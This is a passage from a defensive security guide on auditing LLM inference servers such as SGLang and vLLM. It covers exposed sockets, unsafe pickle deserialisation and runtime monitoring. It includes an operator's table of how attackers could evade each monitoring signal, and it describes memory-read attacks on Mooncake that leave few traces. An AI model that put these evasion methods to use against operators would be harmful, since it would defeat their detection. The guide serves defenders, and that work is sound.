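Local address      Process    PID
0.0.0.0:22         sshd       812
10.0.1.11:8000     vllm       4100
10.0.1.11:5600     vllm       4163
0.0.0.0:55381      vllm       4163
127.0.0.1:14579    vllm       4163
10.0.1.11:30000    python3    5200
0.0.0.0:30001      python3    5200
10.0.1.11:5555     python3    5231
```

Apart from remote login on port 22, two sockets listen on every interface. Port 55381 is a TCPStore, which does so by default. Port 30001 is SGLang's broker, which is configured to listen on 127.0.0.1, but version 0.5.9 ignores that setting. Someone who reviewed only the configuration would have missed the problem.

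The command shows only one network namespace, which is a separate set of network interfaces and ports. A container usually has its own, so the operator must run the command there too. Some dangerous connections don't involve a listening port. For example, LMDeploy's engine connected to the attacker. `sudo ss -tnp state established` lists such connections while they are open. RDMA connections appear in neither list, but `rdma resource show qp` can show them and their processes if the network card's driver supports it.

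#### Step 3: reachability

From the decode node, the operator can run `nc -vz 10.0.1.11 30001`, which opens a TCP connection and closes it without sending a message. Success means the port is reachable. A timeout usually means a firewall dropped the packets, while "connection refused" usually means nothing is listening at that address.

The operator should repeat this check from every place that an attacker might control, such as the router, another container on the same host and a machine outside the cluster, because the results can differ. For example, Kubernetes network policies always allow traffic to a pod from the node it runs on.

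Testing only the documented ports can miss services on random ports, such as the broadcast socket in older multi-node versions of vLLM. `nmap -p- 10.0.1.11` tries all 65,535 TCP ports. In the example, the decode node can reach every port in the listing except 14579.

#### Step 4: decoders

The next command searches SGLang's installed code for functions that decode pickles:

```
grep -rnE 'recv_pyobj|(pickle|dill)\.loads?|Unpickler' /path/to/site-packages/sglang
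```

It also finds calls to `cloudpickle.loads`, but it misses code that imports the function under another name, such as `from pickle import loads`. The operator should search for such imports and for `torch.load`, which can also decode pickles. Searching the whole `site-packages` directory covers dependencies such as AITER, where a copied file may contain the same flaw.

For every result, the operator must check where the bytes come from. SGLang's `replay_request_dump.py` unpickles a file, so an attacker must first get a malicious file onto the machine and have someone load it. `scheduler_client.py` unpickles bytes from the broker's socket on port 30001, so anyone who can connect to that port can send them.

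The operator also has to trace both ends of a connection. In March 2026, Orca Security gave lower priority to `recv_pyobj()` calls in SGLang's scheduler client because the client connects to internal scheduler endpoints. In May, CERT/CC published CVE-2026-7301, the flaw in the image scheduler's socket. That socket, on port 5555 in the example, is probably the other end of the connection that Orca had considered internal.

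#### Step 5: versions and settings

Version 0.5.10 is listed as the fix for the broker flaw, but upgrading to it would leave port 5555 vulnerable. GCVE's *GHSA-gwv6-pq6m-p3rq* (2026) lists 0.5.12 as the last version affected by CVE-2026-7301 but lists no fixed version, so the operator should check the code of 0.5.13 before relying on it.

Whether a flaw applies can depend on settings as well as the version. A scanner may flag vLLM 0.9.1 for CVE-2025-30165, but the flaw applies only if the operator uses the old V0 engine with tensor parallelism across hosts. The operator should also check versions inside the running container, because the host may have a different copy of the package.

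After five steps, the results for the example are:

| Port | What the inspection found | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | Remote login | Admit only the administrator |
| 8000 and 30000 | HTTP servers | Admit only the router |
| 5600 | NIXL handshake | Admit only the decode node |
| 14579 | Local connections only | None |
| 55381 | TCPStore on all interfaces, with no patch to install | Block |
| 30001 | Broker that unpickles messages | Block and upgrade |
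| 5555 | Scheduler that unpickles messages | Block, and upgrade beyond 0.5.12 after checking the code |

The firewall rules described earlier would block the last three ports.

#### Step 6: optional features

If the operator had inspected this SGLang installation while it served only text, ports 30001 and 5555 would not have appeared. Separate encoders and the expert-parallel backup would open more sockets.

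This step is safest on a test machine. The operator starts the engine with no optional features, then with each feature alone, and finally with the combination used in production, and compares the socket lists. For five features, this takes seven starts, whereas testing every combination would take 32. Each run should include a few requests, since some sockets open only when a feature is first used.

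### Watching the engine while it runs

An inspection covers one moment, and an attacker may arrive later through a flaw nobody knows about. Monitoring can catch some of these attacks. For SGLang, Orca Security recommends looking for unexpected child processes, files in unusual places, outbound connections to unknown destinations and unexpected connections to the broker's port. Each of these signals has gaps:

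| Signal | Normal on the prefill node | Suspicious | How an attacker could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child processes | A stable set of workers | A shell, `curl`, `wget` or `nc` | Run code inside the existing Python process |
| Outbound connections | A few known services | An unknown address | Send data over an existing connection |
| Peers on internal ports | The decode node on port 5600 | Any other machine | Attack from the decode node |
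| New files | Logs and compiled code | A script in `/tmp` | Keep everything in memory |

The operator first needs a record of normal behaviour. Engines start several processes and may run compilers while they load a model, so an alarm for every child process would go off at each start. Once the model has loaded, a production server's processes and connections should change little, so a new shell deserves immediate attention. The operator should store the records on another machine, because an attacker who controls the engine may be able to delete local ones.

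Oligo Security says its commercial product detects when a program calls `recv_pyobj()` and then `pickle.loads()`, and can tell malicious pickles from legitimate ones. Detecting the calls is plausible, since a monitoring tool can record which functions a program calls. Identifying malicious pickles is harder because legitimate ones also call functions, for instance to rebuild tensors. Oligo's article on ShadowMQ gives no detection rate or number of false alarms. Oligo also says the product catches other combinations of ZeroMQ and pickle, but that wouldn't cover LightLLM's WebSockets or the memory flaws in Mooncake.

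Attacks that only read memory are much harder to notice. In the Mooncake flaw, an attacker connects to the data port and requests bytes at a chosen address. The engine starts no new process and opens no outbound connection, because the data leaves through the connection the attacker made. Checking connections against a list of permitted peers would reveal an unknown machine, but not a compromised decode node that normally fetches caches through the same port.

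Tools that monitor processes and system calls don't detect RDMA reads. The network card's traffic counters can show the total amount of data transferred, but an attacker doesn't need to take much. A prefill node that sends 100 of the 2.6 GB caches from the earlier example each minute transfers 260 GB. Stealing one prompt's cache would add 1% to that minute's total, which is probably less than the normal variation. Reading one layer of the cache, which is enough for the collision attack, would add only about 0.01%.
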